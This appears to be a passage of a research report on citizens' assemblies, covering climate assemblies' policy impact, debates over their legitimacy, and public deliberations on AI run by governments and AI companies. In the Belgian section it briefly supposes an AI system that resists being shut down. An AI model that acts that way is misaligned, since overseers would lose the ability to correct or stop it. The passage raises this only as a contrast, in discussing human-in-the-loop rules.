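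The Convention's proposal to add environmental protection to the first article of the constitution failed. Both houses had to agree on the same text before a referendum could take place, and the Senate objected to the word "guarantees", which it feared would oblige the state to achieve results. The government then dropped the proposal. The Convention's members had voted against putting most of their other proposals to a referendum because they feared the electorate would reject them.

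The clearest success was in limiting construction on open land. The law required France to halve the rate of such construction within ten years and reach a net rate of zero by 2050. Officials told Pfeffer's team that the Convention had turned a lost battle inside government into a victory, despite opposition from mayors and businesses, and had moved the debate forward by ten years.

Some of these measures have since been weakened. Hervé-Fournereau and Jolivet (2026), in *Instruments of Climate Mitigation and Energy Transition*, report that a growing list of exempt projects has gradually left the land target with little substance. In April 2026 lawmakers also voted to abolish the low-emission zones that the 2021 law had provided for. The land target still counts as an effect in Pfeffer's figures because they cover decisions made in the first few years after each assembly.

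### Why the French tallies disagree

Estimates of the Convention's success vary. In June 2021 Courant, in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, reported that 10 per cent of the proposals had been accepted unchanged, 37 per cent modified or watered down, and 53 per cent rejected. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the proposals and another 51 per cent in modified form. Pfeffer's figure is 33 per cent.

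Courant wrote before parliament had passed the main law, which explains some of the gap. Most of the rest comes from what each researcher counted. Averchenkova and colleagues' two categories cover about 106 of the 149 proposals, more than twice the 48 that Pfeffer's team could credit with changing a decision. Many of the others presumably matched something the government already intended to do, or left too little evidence to tell. The word "modified" also covers both small and large changes. A ban on flights that a train could replace in three hours and 50 minutes would be a modified version of the original proposal, and so is the much weaker ban that France adopted.

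The causal measure can be too strict, though, because it is applied to one decision at a time and can miss a gradual change in what politicians are willing to discuss. Averchenkova and colleagues found that some of the proposals hadn't been part of the established political debate before the Convention took them up.

Averchenkova and colleagues also found evidence that the French government adopted proposals selectively. It favoured incentives over rules and responded more readily to detailed proposals. When Pfeffer's team asked why proposals had failed, interviewees most often mentioned opposition from interest groups, other ministries and members of parliament. One said that a proposal's fate depended only on whether the opposition was "sufficiently violent". Some also thought that assembly members had heard too little from business, which gave opponents a fair argument. A post on Verfassungsblog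 also blames the assembly's broad mandate, because a long list of unrelated measures encourages a government to pick the ones it likes.

An AI assembly could expect the same treatment. A government might fund safety research and encourage voluntary reporting, then drop the licensing scheme that members considered essential. Members could make it harder to pick and choose by agreeing on a few linked proposals and saying which depend on each other.

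### Five assemblies with little or no effect

Scotland's Climate Assembly is the best-documented case of ambitious proposals that did not affect policy. The Scottish Parliament passed a climate law in 2019 that required the government to commission it. Its 105 members met over seven weekends to decide how Scotland could tackle the climate emergency effectively and fairly. Einhauser (2025), in *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, found that most of their recommendations went beyond existing policy and that none of them affected a policy decision.

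Einhauser mainly blames weak support from the commissioning body, and adds that some recommendations were poor. Some people in government also thought parliament had forced the assembly on them. Einhauser is one of Pfeffer's co-authors and wrote the thesis as part of the same project, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. An earlier evaluation judged the Scottish proposals broadly in line with government policy, but Einhauser points out that this evaluation seems to have relied on the government's own response.

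Climate Assembly UK was a parliamentary project meant to help MPs hold ministers to account, and ministers took little part in it. It covered so many subjects that members divided them among groups. Officials then doubted whether each group's conclusions represented the whole assembly.

Austria's governing parties, the Conservatives and the Greens, both supported the climate assembly at first. It soon came to look like a Green project, and the Conservatives openly called it unrepresentative. In Berlin, the Green climate minister used the city's assembly to pressure coalition partners, but the assembly had to compete with separate consultations of experts and interest groups on the same plan.

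Germany's national assembly is the closest to what an AI safety group could organise by itself. Civil society organisations set it up shortly before the 2021 election, hoping to influence the next government's coalition agreement. No institution had asked for it, and nobody with the power to act had promised to respond. It cost €1.9 million and brought together 160 people, but the researchers found no policy decision that it changed.

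### Ireland's route through parliament

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent two weekends on climate change in late 2017 and made 13 recommendations, each supported by at least 80 per cent of members. Parliament then created an all-party committee, which considered the recommendations, took its own evidence and reported in March 2019. The government published a climate action plan that June, and a 2021 law set a target of climate neutrality by 2050 and introduced carbon budgets.

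The committee gave politicians from every party a reason to study the recommendations and a chance to adapt them before the government had to decide. It also filtered out some recommendations. Neither the plan nor the law included a tax on greenhouse gases from farming, which 89 per cent of the assembly's members had supported.

It is unclear how much the assembly contributed. Pfeffer's team didn't study Ireland, and *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Duvic-Paoli, 2022) stresses how hard it is to know whether policy would have been different without an assembly. Ireland was already missing its European emissions targets, and the Green Party joined the government in 2020, before the law passed. Still, Irish politicians, unlike Scottish ministers, used the assembly's work as the starting point for their own. RETOOL's *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*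 (2025), which includes an Irish case study, also emphasises close links to political institutions.

### The 2026 global assembly

The planned global assembly on genome editing has not met, but one on food and climate has. Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes how an algorithm picked points on a world map, weighted by population and with slightly more in regions threatened by climate change. Local organisations looked for possible participants around each point, and the organisers selected 105 members from those candidates. The members came from more than 60 countries and met online for 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March. They had to say what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share and eat food, so they could at least answer "none".

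The 105 citizens in the assembly agreed on 22 "Calls to Action", each with at least 85 per cent support. One would reserve three-quarters of farming subsidies for sustainable practices. Another would phase down industrial animal farming, support for which rose by 29 percentage points during the deliberations, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). An employee of the Iswe Foundation, which supports such assemblies, wrote the article, so its claim that the citizens "helped shape" the agenda deserves some scepticism.

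The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* links the project to Brazil's presidency of the UN climate talks, and the organisers hope to feed the results into those talks. But the assembly met after Brazil had hosted the main conference in November 2025, and by then the presidency had lost much of its influence. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that the organisers shared the calls with policymakers, scientists and journalists at London Climate Action Week in June. None of these accounts names a government that has changed a policy as a result.

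The global assembly shows that organisers can bring together a varied group from around the world in a few months, which would be useful for AI. It doesn't settle who would act on the group's advice. A national assembly can address its advice to one government, but a global one needs dozens of governments to agree, and each can wait for the others to respond first.

### What made France different

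Pfeffer attributes the French result mainly to political leaders, who delegated real influence to the Convention and then stayed involved. Macron's "without filter" promise drew unusual attention to the Convention. Journalists, campaigners and opposition parties could compare every weakened proposal with that promise, and their pressure helped the proposals' supporters inside government. Macron also told ministers to write a new law based on the Convention's work. In Berlin, by contrast, officials treated the recommendations as possible additions to a plan they already had.

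The Convention had far more influence than any other assembly in the study, but constant complaints about broken promises left many people thinking it had failed. A more modest promise might have avoided that disappointment, though it might also have put less pressure on the government.

Detailed proposals probably helped, since ministries can use a draft clause more easily than a general aim. But the French members had lawyers working with them because the government had asked for legislation, so the detail was partly a result of that request. Ministries may also have added detail to proposals they liked. *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, an earlier presentation of the research by Pfeffer and Newig, lists several follow-up meetings among the things that helped in France. These meetings may also partly reflect the government's commitment, since a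 president who has staked his reputation on an assembly has good reason to hold them.

Timing mattered in at least two cases. The French government needed a new plan because the yellow vests had defeated its climate tax. The German organisers aimed to influence a coalition agreement, but its negotiators had many other issues to settle and no obligation to the assembly. An AI assembly might find a similar opening after a serious incident, though the French process took more than two years from announcement to law.

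Only one of the six assemblies clearly succeeded, so nobody can separate these explanations statistically. France had the strongest mandate, the largest budget, the most legal help and a recent political crisis all at once. The other five cases do show that a well-designed assembly is not enough. Scotland's was carefully run and gave its members plenty of time, but it changed nothing.

Pfeffer and a co-author use a thought experiment to argue that publicity can push an inactive government to move, but may be a risk when a government wants to act and fears a public backlash. An AI safety group planning an assembly would therefore need to know whether ministers are unwilling to regulate or willing but afraid of a backlash.

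Pfeffer suggests assemblies could depend less on the goodwill of particular leaders if they had formal powers, such as a right to put a proposal on parliament's agenda or to delay a law. That would help with AI, where ministers' interest comes and goes. But in most countries only the politicians in office could grant such powers, so somebody would first have to persuade them.

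## Whether people outside the room accept the result

If assemblies had the formal powers that Pfeffer suggests, unelected people would help decide the law. In a country with 50 million adults, an assembly of 100 includes one adult in every 500,000. Everyone else doesn't hear the evidence or join the discussions, and can't vote the members out if they dislike the result.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that letting minipublics make binding decisions would make a political system less democratic, even if the decisions were good. On this view, people govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they must obey, for reasons that others have explained and that they can accept. People who must obey an assembly that hasn't persuaded them are deferring to it rather than governing themselves.

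Supporters of binding assemblies could answer that members know more than the rest of the public after several days of study. But a panel of specialists might know even more, and so might an assembly that added some foreigners and left out biased citizens. If being better informed gives a group the right to decide, it is also hard to explain why the uninformed public should vote in elections.

A random sample holds much the same opinions as the country on the first morning, so supporters could say instead that the members are roughly like everyone else. By the last day many members have changed their minds, which was the purpose of the exercise, and they no longer speak for people who haven't. For instance, about a third of the Republicans at America in One Room still wanted fewer refugees at the end, so a Republican with that view who wasn't there couldn't assume that taking part would have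 changed their mind.

Lafont later distinguished political deference from reflective and informational deference in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*. The distinction matters because everyone relies on other people for information, and objecting to that would rule out using experts at all.

Lafont also thinks bypassing the public is risky in practice. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed handing criminal sentencing to a commission of experts and citizens, so that politicians couldn't exploit public anger after a terrible crime. Lafont replies that European countries are safe from calls to bring back the death penalty because most Europeans have a settled view against it. By the same reasoning, if an assembly imposed a limit on AI training before the public was persuaded it was needed, politicians could easily attack it by blaming it for lost jobs.

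UnHerd's *Don't be fooled by citizens' assemblies* argues more bluntly that elites treat the decisions they like as democratic, and hold assemblies because they expect to get those decisions. If governments held climate assemblies for that reason, they were usually disappointed, since the assemblies mostly asked them to do more than they wanted. The objection fits campaigners better, because an AI safety group that pays for an assembly probably does expect the assembly's members to end up worried about AI.

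### Assemblies that only advise

Nearly all assemblies give advice and leave the decision to a parliament or to voters. That removes most of Lafont's objection, and she suggests several uses for such assemblies. If members disagree with majority opinion after learning about the subject, a minority can cite them as evidence that its case should be reconsidered. If members agree with the majority but the law conflicts with their view, politicians can no longer say that voters hold that view only because they don't understand the subject.

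The use of assemblies that best suits AI risk is to examine subjects on which the public has no opinion yet. Lafont's examples include gene editing and trade agreements negotiated in secret. An assembly could identify decisions with stakes so high that everyone should know about them, and publicise them. Its main purpose would be to start a public debate, and its recommendations would matter less.

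All of this depends on people hearing about the assembly and knowing roughly how it works. Pfeffer notes that national climate assemblies have attracted little public attention, with France the likely exception. An assembly also competes for attention with parties, companies and campaigners who are better at getting it.

An assembly can also prepare a referendum or, like the Citizens' Initiative Reviews, write a guide for voters. This comes closest to meeting Lafont's standard because everyone gets both the reasons and a vote. Defenders of binding assemblies can reply that most citizens never hear the reasons for most laws parliament passes. But voters can remove a parliament, whereas assembly members who claimed the final say would have to answer Estlund's question about what makes them boss.

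### Does an assembly's support change minds?

Ársælsson, Gastil and Pfeffer tested whether people become more willing to accept an unpopular policy when an assembly recommends it. They ran three surveys in the United States (2021, 2022 and 2024), with about 6,000 people in total, and one in Germany (2021), with about 1,500. Respondents said whether they supported a carbon tax, spent a little over a minute reading a text, and then answered again. Most read an argument for the tax, attributed at random to the government, an environmental group, a minipublic or, in the last two surveys, a consortium of scientists. A control group read about something else.

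The tax would have cost the average consumer about $50 a month in the first two years. Many people in the control group turned against it once they learned the price. An endorsement reduced the share who became less supportive by about four percentage points and raised the share who became more supportive by seven.

The 2024 tax was redistributive. Households with incomes above $250,000 would pay an extra $100 a month, those on moderate incomes would pay nothing overall, and those below the poverty line would get about $60 back. Endorsements of this tax raised support among some people and lowered it among others, so average support did not clearly change.

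The minipublic's endorsement persuaded people about as much as the government's or the environmental groups', although Ársælsson and colleagues had predicted that it would persuade them most. Scientists' endorsement was more persuasive, but only the American survey included scientists. It worked at least as well on Republicans as on Democrats, even though conservatives are often thought to distrust climate science. Respondents rated the government as the least credible source, yet its endorsement worked about as well as the minipublic's, which suggests that people responded mostly to the argument.

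An AI campaigner could reasonably conclude that an assembly is an expensive way to get an endorsement, although the minipublic in these surveys was hypothetical and few Americans have heard of a real one. Climate scientists also agree on the main facts, whereas scientists could publicly recommend opposite policies on AI. It is unclear how much some scientists' endorsement would help in that case.

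Experiments on choosing between policies are slightly more favourable to assemblies. In *Citizen assemblies can enhance political feasibility of ambitious climate policies*, Kuntze and Fesenfeld ran a conjoint experiment in August 2020. They asked 624 Germans to choose between pairs of climate packages, randomly varying who had proposed each package and how strict its measures were. People were 6.5 percentage points more likely to choose a package if a citizens' assembly had proposed it than if the government had, and 7.7 points more likely if an expert panel had. Strict limits, such as meat-free days and bans on driving in city centres, made people 7 to 8 points less likely to choose a package, so a proposal from an assembly or expert panel could roughly offset the effect of one such limit.

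The sample left out anyone who didn't believe in climate change, and so probably many of the people hardest to win over. A later conjoint study by Fesenfeld and colleagues (2025), which Pfeffer summarises, found that people preferred packages from expert commissions to those from governments, but preferred packages from assemblies to those from governments only in Germany. Pfeffer points out that these studies show which of two packages people like better, not whether the proposer persuaded anyone.

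Participants in these experiments didn't hear from opponents. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) studies two carbon taxes that Washington State voters rejected in 2016 and 2018, although national surveys showed majority support for such a tax. It estimates that the campaigns reduced support by 20 percentage points. An assembly's endorsement would have to withstand a similar campaign if AI companies fought its proposals.

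### People who lose

People who get the policy they wanted seldom complain about how it was made. The harder test is whether people who don't get their preferred outcome still accept it as legitimate, which *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) calls losers' consent.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested this on 1,309 Irish adults. Each person said whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then read about an imaginary decision that went against their answer. Either parliament or a referendum made the decision. In some versions there was no citizens' assembly beforehand. In others, an assembly had recommended the final decision, or had sided with the respondent and been overruled. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression results, on scales from 0 to 10.

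| Who decided | Citizens' assembly | How fair the process was | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |

An assembly made people on the losing side more willing to accept the result, but mainly when the final decision followed its advice. A referendum without an assembly increased their acceptance more than an assembly whose advice parliament followed. The assembly's effect was mostly among people with little trust in politicians, which is useful because governments have the most trouble reaching them.

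People who did not get the policy they wanted were no angrier when an imaginary government overruled an assembly than when it never held one. This is reassuring for ministers, but that government had made no promise like Macron's, which left many people in France feeling cheated.

In 2022, a climate assembly of 100 residents and cross-border workers in Luxembourg met over five weekends and made 56 recommendations. The government added five new measures to its national climate plan as a result. *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey of 1,777 people about five of the stricter proposals, including fewer livestock and higher carbon taxes. People's willingness to accept a proposal depended most on whether they agreed with it. Those who disagreed were more willing to accept it if they considered climate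 assemblies fair. People who consider assemblies fair may be more trusting in general, so the survey can't show that the assembly caused their acceptance.

Hearing from people who disagree with them may also help losers accept a result. Fulay and colleagues had an AI system interview people about their lives and their views on work-related policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. Participants in an experiment then lost a vote on each policy. Those who could explore a display of other people's recorded experiences found the decisions more legitimate and thought better of their opponents. The experiment had only 181 participants, all paid online workers, and none of the decisions was real. But this approach answers part of Lafont's complaint, because it gives people who were never in the room some of the reasons, and it costs much less than holding more assemblies.

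### Real votes in Ireland and British Columbia

Supporters of citizens' assemblies most often cite Ireland's 2018 vote on abortion. In 2017 an assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban, and 64 per cent of its members favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Many politicians had not expected the members to go so far. An all-party committee accepted the main idea but dropped some proposals, including allowing abortion for serious foetal conditions that are not fatal. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters agreed to remove the ban.

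Ireland's assembly on abortion was unusually well known. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of voters had heard of it and about half could identify basic features, such as its random selection of members. But polls had shown a majority for loosening the abortion ban before the assembly met, and the referendum followed decades of campaigning. The assembly probably did more to convince politicians that a referendum was safe than to change how people voted.

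Six years later, in March 2024, voters rejected two amendments that also began with a citizens' assembly. The assembly on gender equality had recommended replacing a clause about women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's text committed the state only to "strive" to support care that family members give one another. Some disability campaigners objected that this treated care as the family's responsibility. The care amendment was rejected by 73.9 per cent of voters.

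The rewriting doesn't fully explain the defeat, because 67.7 per cent of voters also rejected the other amendment, which was fairly close to what the assembly had asked for. It would have extended the constitution's protection of the family to "durable relationships" outside marriage. Voters complained that they didn't know what the phrase meant, and the campaign was short. Politicians had also trimmed the assembly's proposals in 2018 and still won easily. A proposal's origin in an assembly evidently doesn't save it if people find the text unclear, and a government that weakens the text also gives the assembly's natural supporters a reason to vote no.

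In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in the Canadian province of British Columbia spent most of a year on the province's voting system. They chose the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, by 146 votes to 7. The government put the proposal to voters unchanged in a referendum in May 2005. It won 57.7 per cent of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but failed because the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent. Germann and colleagues list the proposal among those that were not honoured, although most voters had accepted it.

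Many of those voters knew little about the new system. In surveys during the campaign, the political scientist Fred Cutler and colleagues found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, some because its members had become experts and others because they were ordinary people. This is the trust Lafont objects to, although these voters were free to withhold it. When the province voted again in 2009, memories of the assembly were fading and both campaigns had public money. Support fell by about 19 points, to 39 per cent. That drop is close to the effect of the campaigns in Washington State, though other things had also changed in the four years between the votes.

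### How people judge lobbying and expert commissions

Elite persuasion is rarely tested this way, because most people never learn that a briefing took place. If ControlAI's amendment became law, the public would see a vote in parliament. Participants on the losing side in the Irish experiment rated that procedure the least fair. There seems to be no comparable experiment in which people learn that a law came out of private meetings with campaigners.

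People dislike private influence when they think about it. In Kuntze and Fesenfeld's survey, 68 per cent of Germans thought businesses had too much say in climate policy, and the same share wanted citizens to have more. A headline about a well-funded advocacy group drafting amendments for MPs would probably not encourage people to see the group differently from a company.

On the conjoint evidence, people like expert commissions about as much as assemblies, so the advantage in public acceptance that supporters claim for assemblies is over ordinary government, not over experts. Many of the Germans Kuntze and Fesenfeld interviewed didn't fully trust either citizens or experts alone. They wanted citizens to contribute everyday experience and experts to contribute technical knowledge.

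People can expect too much of experts and also distrust them, as the title of *Between inflated expectations and inherent distrust* suggests. For that paper, Fritz, Losi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22,222 people in 22 countries and held 44 focus groups about technologies that would remove carbon dioxide from the air or reflect sunlight. Agreement among insiders doesn't always end a dispute either. Germany's Coal Commission had 28 members from business, unions, environmental groups, science and local politics. They agreed on a plan to phase out coal, but their consensus failed to end the controversy, according to *Legitimizing sustainability transitions through stakeholder participation*.

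The public trusts AI companies and their regulators less than it trusts climate scientists. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. A later Pew survey of 25 countries found that a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 44 per cent in the US. Both surveys predate the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so confidence may have fallen since.

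People may not accept an AI policy even if it makes AI safer. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people judge power partly by who gave someone the right to use it, and compares AI developers with social media companies. Social media gave billions of people new ways to speak, but the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board that works much like a court. In Abiri's view, such a body can make individual decisions fairer, but it can't justify Meta's power to set the rules. Similarly, writing excellent safety rules, or persuading a ministry to adopt them, would not justify an AI company's power.

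Abiri recommends making the rules in institutions that people already recognise, explaining them in familiar terms, and giving people a real way to challenge decisions. A private memo to a minister's adviser meets none of these conditions, but advocates who brief legislators can meet some of them by publishing their briefings, their funding and the amendments they draft, and by asking for an open debate before the vote.

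### What acceptance can and cannot show

Public acceptance doesn't settle whether an authority has the right to decide. In some surveys from the endorsement experiments, a fictional minipublic's recommendation made people more favourable to a tax. An assembly with a biased programme or a rigged lottery would earn the same trust from anyone who read only a short description of it. Acceptance can also be low when the process was fair, because people who hate a result often decide that the process must have been unfair.

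Evidence about acceptance is more useful when people give their reasons. The disability campaigners in Ireland, for example, pointed to a real difference between what the assembly had asked for and what the government offered. Such complaints can reveal that a process excluded someone or misreported its results, which would be a defect even if nobody had noticed.

Researchers could also ask people whether they accept an assembly's result, disclose who paid for the assembly, who wrote its question and who chose its experts, and then ask again. They could do the same for a law that began with a private briefing. The little evidence so far favours assemblies. Kuntze and Fesenfeld's interviewees generally thought better of them after learning how they work, although the researchers had described a well-run one. A process that passed this test would still need an argument for its authority. But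 if people accept a process only as long as they don't know how it works, it has a serious problem by Lafont's standard, because they are not endorsing the decision that was actually made.

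## What public deliberations on AI have found

Several groups of ordinary people have deliberated about AI, and for most of these events the organisers and the questions are public. The questions were mostly about how people should use AI or how chatbots should behave. No government seems to have asked a citizens' assembly how to keep advanced AI under human control, so the evidence on that subject comes from groups with a broader or different remit.

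### The Swiss assembly

The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland is especially useful because its organisers surveyed the public first. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 734 people completed a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and available to attend, and the organisers drew 40 of them in a weighted lottery. The members met for four days over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for the project.

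Many people were already worried about losing control of AI. In the survey, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. That was fewer than worried about hacking and other malicious uses (81 per cent), but slightly more than worried about job losses (59 per cent). Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and 21.3 per cent of all their answers went to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. Data protection received 36.4 per cent of the answers and was the choice of 68 per cent of the people, so the share of people who chose preventing uncontrolled AI was about

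21.3 × (68 ÷ 36.4) ≈ 40 per cent

The members then wrote 20 proposals, none specifically about loss of control. Their requests included a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime. They came closest to the subject in the preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted limits on its capacity to make decisions by itself. But they didn't propose who should set the limits, or how.

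The programme may explain this, because loss of control is not among its listed topics. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction, covering the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, and open models and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Members may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about loss of control, or they may have become less worried. In the exit survey, they reported a more favourable view of AI on average than before.

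Members gave EPFL an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. Yet in one proposal they called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may have had good reasons, since 57 per cent of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 per cent trusted technology companies. The proposal would still be more convincing if the main speaker had not worked at EPFL.

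After the event, the organisers still had to look for ways to bring the proposals into political debate, much like the organisers of Germany's climate assembly.

### Belgium's panel

Belgium's foreign ministry organised a citizens' panel on AI while the country held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty Belgians, chosen by lot, met on three weekends between February and April 2024 to propose a direction for the EU. The Belgian presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024) lists their nine key messages. Among other things, they wanted AI to help workers without replacing them and worried about deepfakes and AI's environmental footprint.

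Two of the messages are relevant to controlling AI. One asks the EU to take the initiative on global agreements, and the other supports keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in or oversees an AI system's decisions. A rule that a doctor must confirm an AI system's diagnosis is a form of control, but it would not help with a system that resisted being shut down. At least one member was thinking about larger dangers and wrote a poem comparing AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom.

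It is hard to say whether the panel had any effect. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran it, explains on its page *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members produced a vision of what is desirable instead of a list of recommendations. A vision gives researchers little to compare with later laws. The panel also came late, holding its first weekend after negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023. Members presented their messages to politicians and companies in May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). In their introduction, they asked decision-makers to follow up and said they were surprised by how little interest the Belgian media had shown.

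Petit and Oleart (2026) make a more serious complaint in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. After observing this panel and a European Commission panel on virtual worlds, they argue that both built support for policies that large technology companies had already shaped through lobbying. By "citizenwashing" they mean creating the appearance of public involvement without seriously considering what people say. In their view, the organisers framed the subject so that members ended up supporting more investment in new technology and more partnerships with companies.

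The Belgian members' text only partly fits this. They warned that AI monopolies would endanger democracy if they used their power against European values, and they suggested a robot tax. Press Club Brussels Europe also published a statement that there was "still some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the AI Act. But members wanted the EU to invest heavily in its own AI, which was already EU policy. Similar conclusions don't prove that anyone steered the members, because people can agree with a policy for their own reasons. Speakers who argued for slower development would have made the panel a better test.

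### Smaller questions, and California's open one

Other deliberations have each dealt with a single use of AI. In Ireland, a patients' organisation convened a jury of 24 people on AI in healthcare between September and December 2024. The jury made 25 recommendations, called for strong regulation and wanted AI always to work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered whether and how an AI system should share out electricity during shortages. Such results can be useful to a hospital or a grid operator, but they reveal little about what people would accept from frontier AI companies.

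A narrow question can suit a government that is ready to act. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, convened about 450 citizens online to discuss AI-generated content and fraud. Fake advertisements using celebrities' faces were a particular problem. A law passed that July made large platforms verify their advertisers. The ministry was waiting for the citizens' answer, but officials were already under pressure to stop the fraud, so it is unclear how much the citizens added.

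The main new exercise of 2026 is California's. The state invited all its residents to comment on AI through an online programme called Engaged California. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), which draws on material from the governor's office, lists the three themes with the most support:

- holding AI companies accountable for harm
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
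- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely

One participant wanted to compel companies to "open up their black box". This first phase was an open consultation, so its results don't represent California's population. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* describes plans for a second phase later in 2026, in which a smaller, representative group would discuss AI's economic and social impact, a topic that may again exclude loss of control.

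### What AI companies asked, and what they changed

AI companies have sponsored some of the largest exercises. Meta has run several Community Forums as deliberative polls with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the principles that should guide chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). A forum a year later covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026) describes another forum on agents, which involved six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and 503 people from the United States and India.

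The share of the 393 American participants in the 2023 forum who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 per cent beforehand to more than half afterwards, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. The Swiss members also became more favourable towards AI. One explanation is that people fear an unfamiliar technology less once they know more about it. Another is that organisations that build or study AI are unlikely to choose a very critical programme.

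The wording of one of the two questions in Meta's 2024 forum was a clearer problem. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". But the question was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which takes personalisation for granted. The 887 participants could suggest limits, but the question didn't cover whether they wanted such agents at all.

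Meta did not decide in advance how it would use the answers. An employee told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" but it was still working out how best to bring such input into its system. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) writes on Meta's behalf that the company published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Publication also lets outsiders compare Meta's products with what participants wanted.

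Anthropic went further by using public input to train an experimental model. In 2023, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, it asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed rules online and voted on one another's suggestions. Landemore notes that the output of the model trained on the resulting "public constitution" was in some areas less biased than that of a model trained on the company's own rules. Participants didn't hear from experts or discuss the rules face to face, so the exercise was closer to a consultation than to an assembly.

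Anthropic used little of this in its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore objects that the public had no part in writing it.

OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI did ask about 1,000 people how its models should behave, and changed some of the written rules they disagreed with.

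| Exercise | Who ran it | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL AI Center, University of Geneva | 40 | AI in society | 20 proposals |
| Belgium, 2024 | Federal government | 60 | The EU's direction on AI | Nine messages to politicians and companies |
| Community Forum, 2023 | Meta, Stanford | 1,545 | Principles for chatbots | Published survey results |
| Community Forum, 2024 | Meta, Stanford | 887 | How AI agents should behave | Published survey results |
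| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic, Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 | Rules for a chatbot | Experimental model, one principle adopted |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | OpenAI | Ten funded teams | Ways to collect public input | Prototype methods |
| Engaged California, 2026 | State government | Any resident | Priorities for AI policy | Report to guide policy |

In all these company projects, the sponsor set the subject and decided what to do with the answers. The sponsors asked how a product should treat its users. They did not ask whether to build a more powerful model, how fast to proceed or how much risk they may impose on other people.

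One advantage of companies as sponsors is that they can act on the results quickly if they want to. Anthropic could train a model on the public's rules without waiting for a legislature. But a company that consults the public about a chatbot's manners may get credit for being democratic while it makes its most important decisions alone. One safeguard is to keep funders from setting the agenda. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a bill, AB 2103, that prohibits outside funders of Engaged California from helping to choose topics or taking part in the deliberation.

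### Do people raise loss of control themselves?

In February 2025 Missions Publiques announced a coalition with Stanford and Yale to hold citizens' assemblies on AI in many countries. A supporter of AI safety work who was not an organiser predicted that safety would rarely come up by default, except perhaps in Britain and the US.

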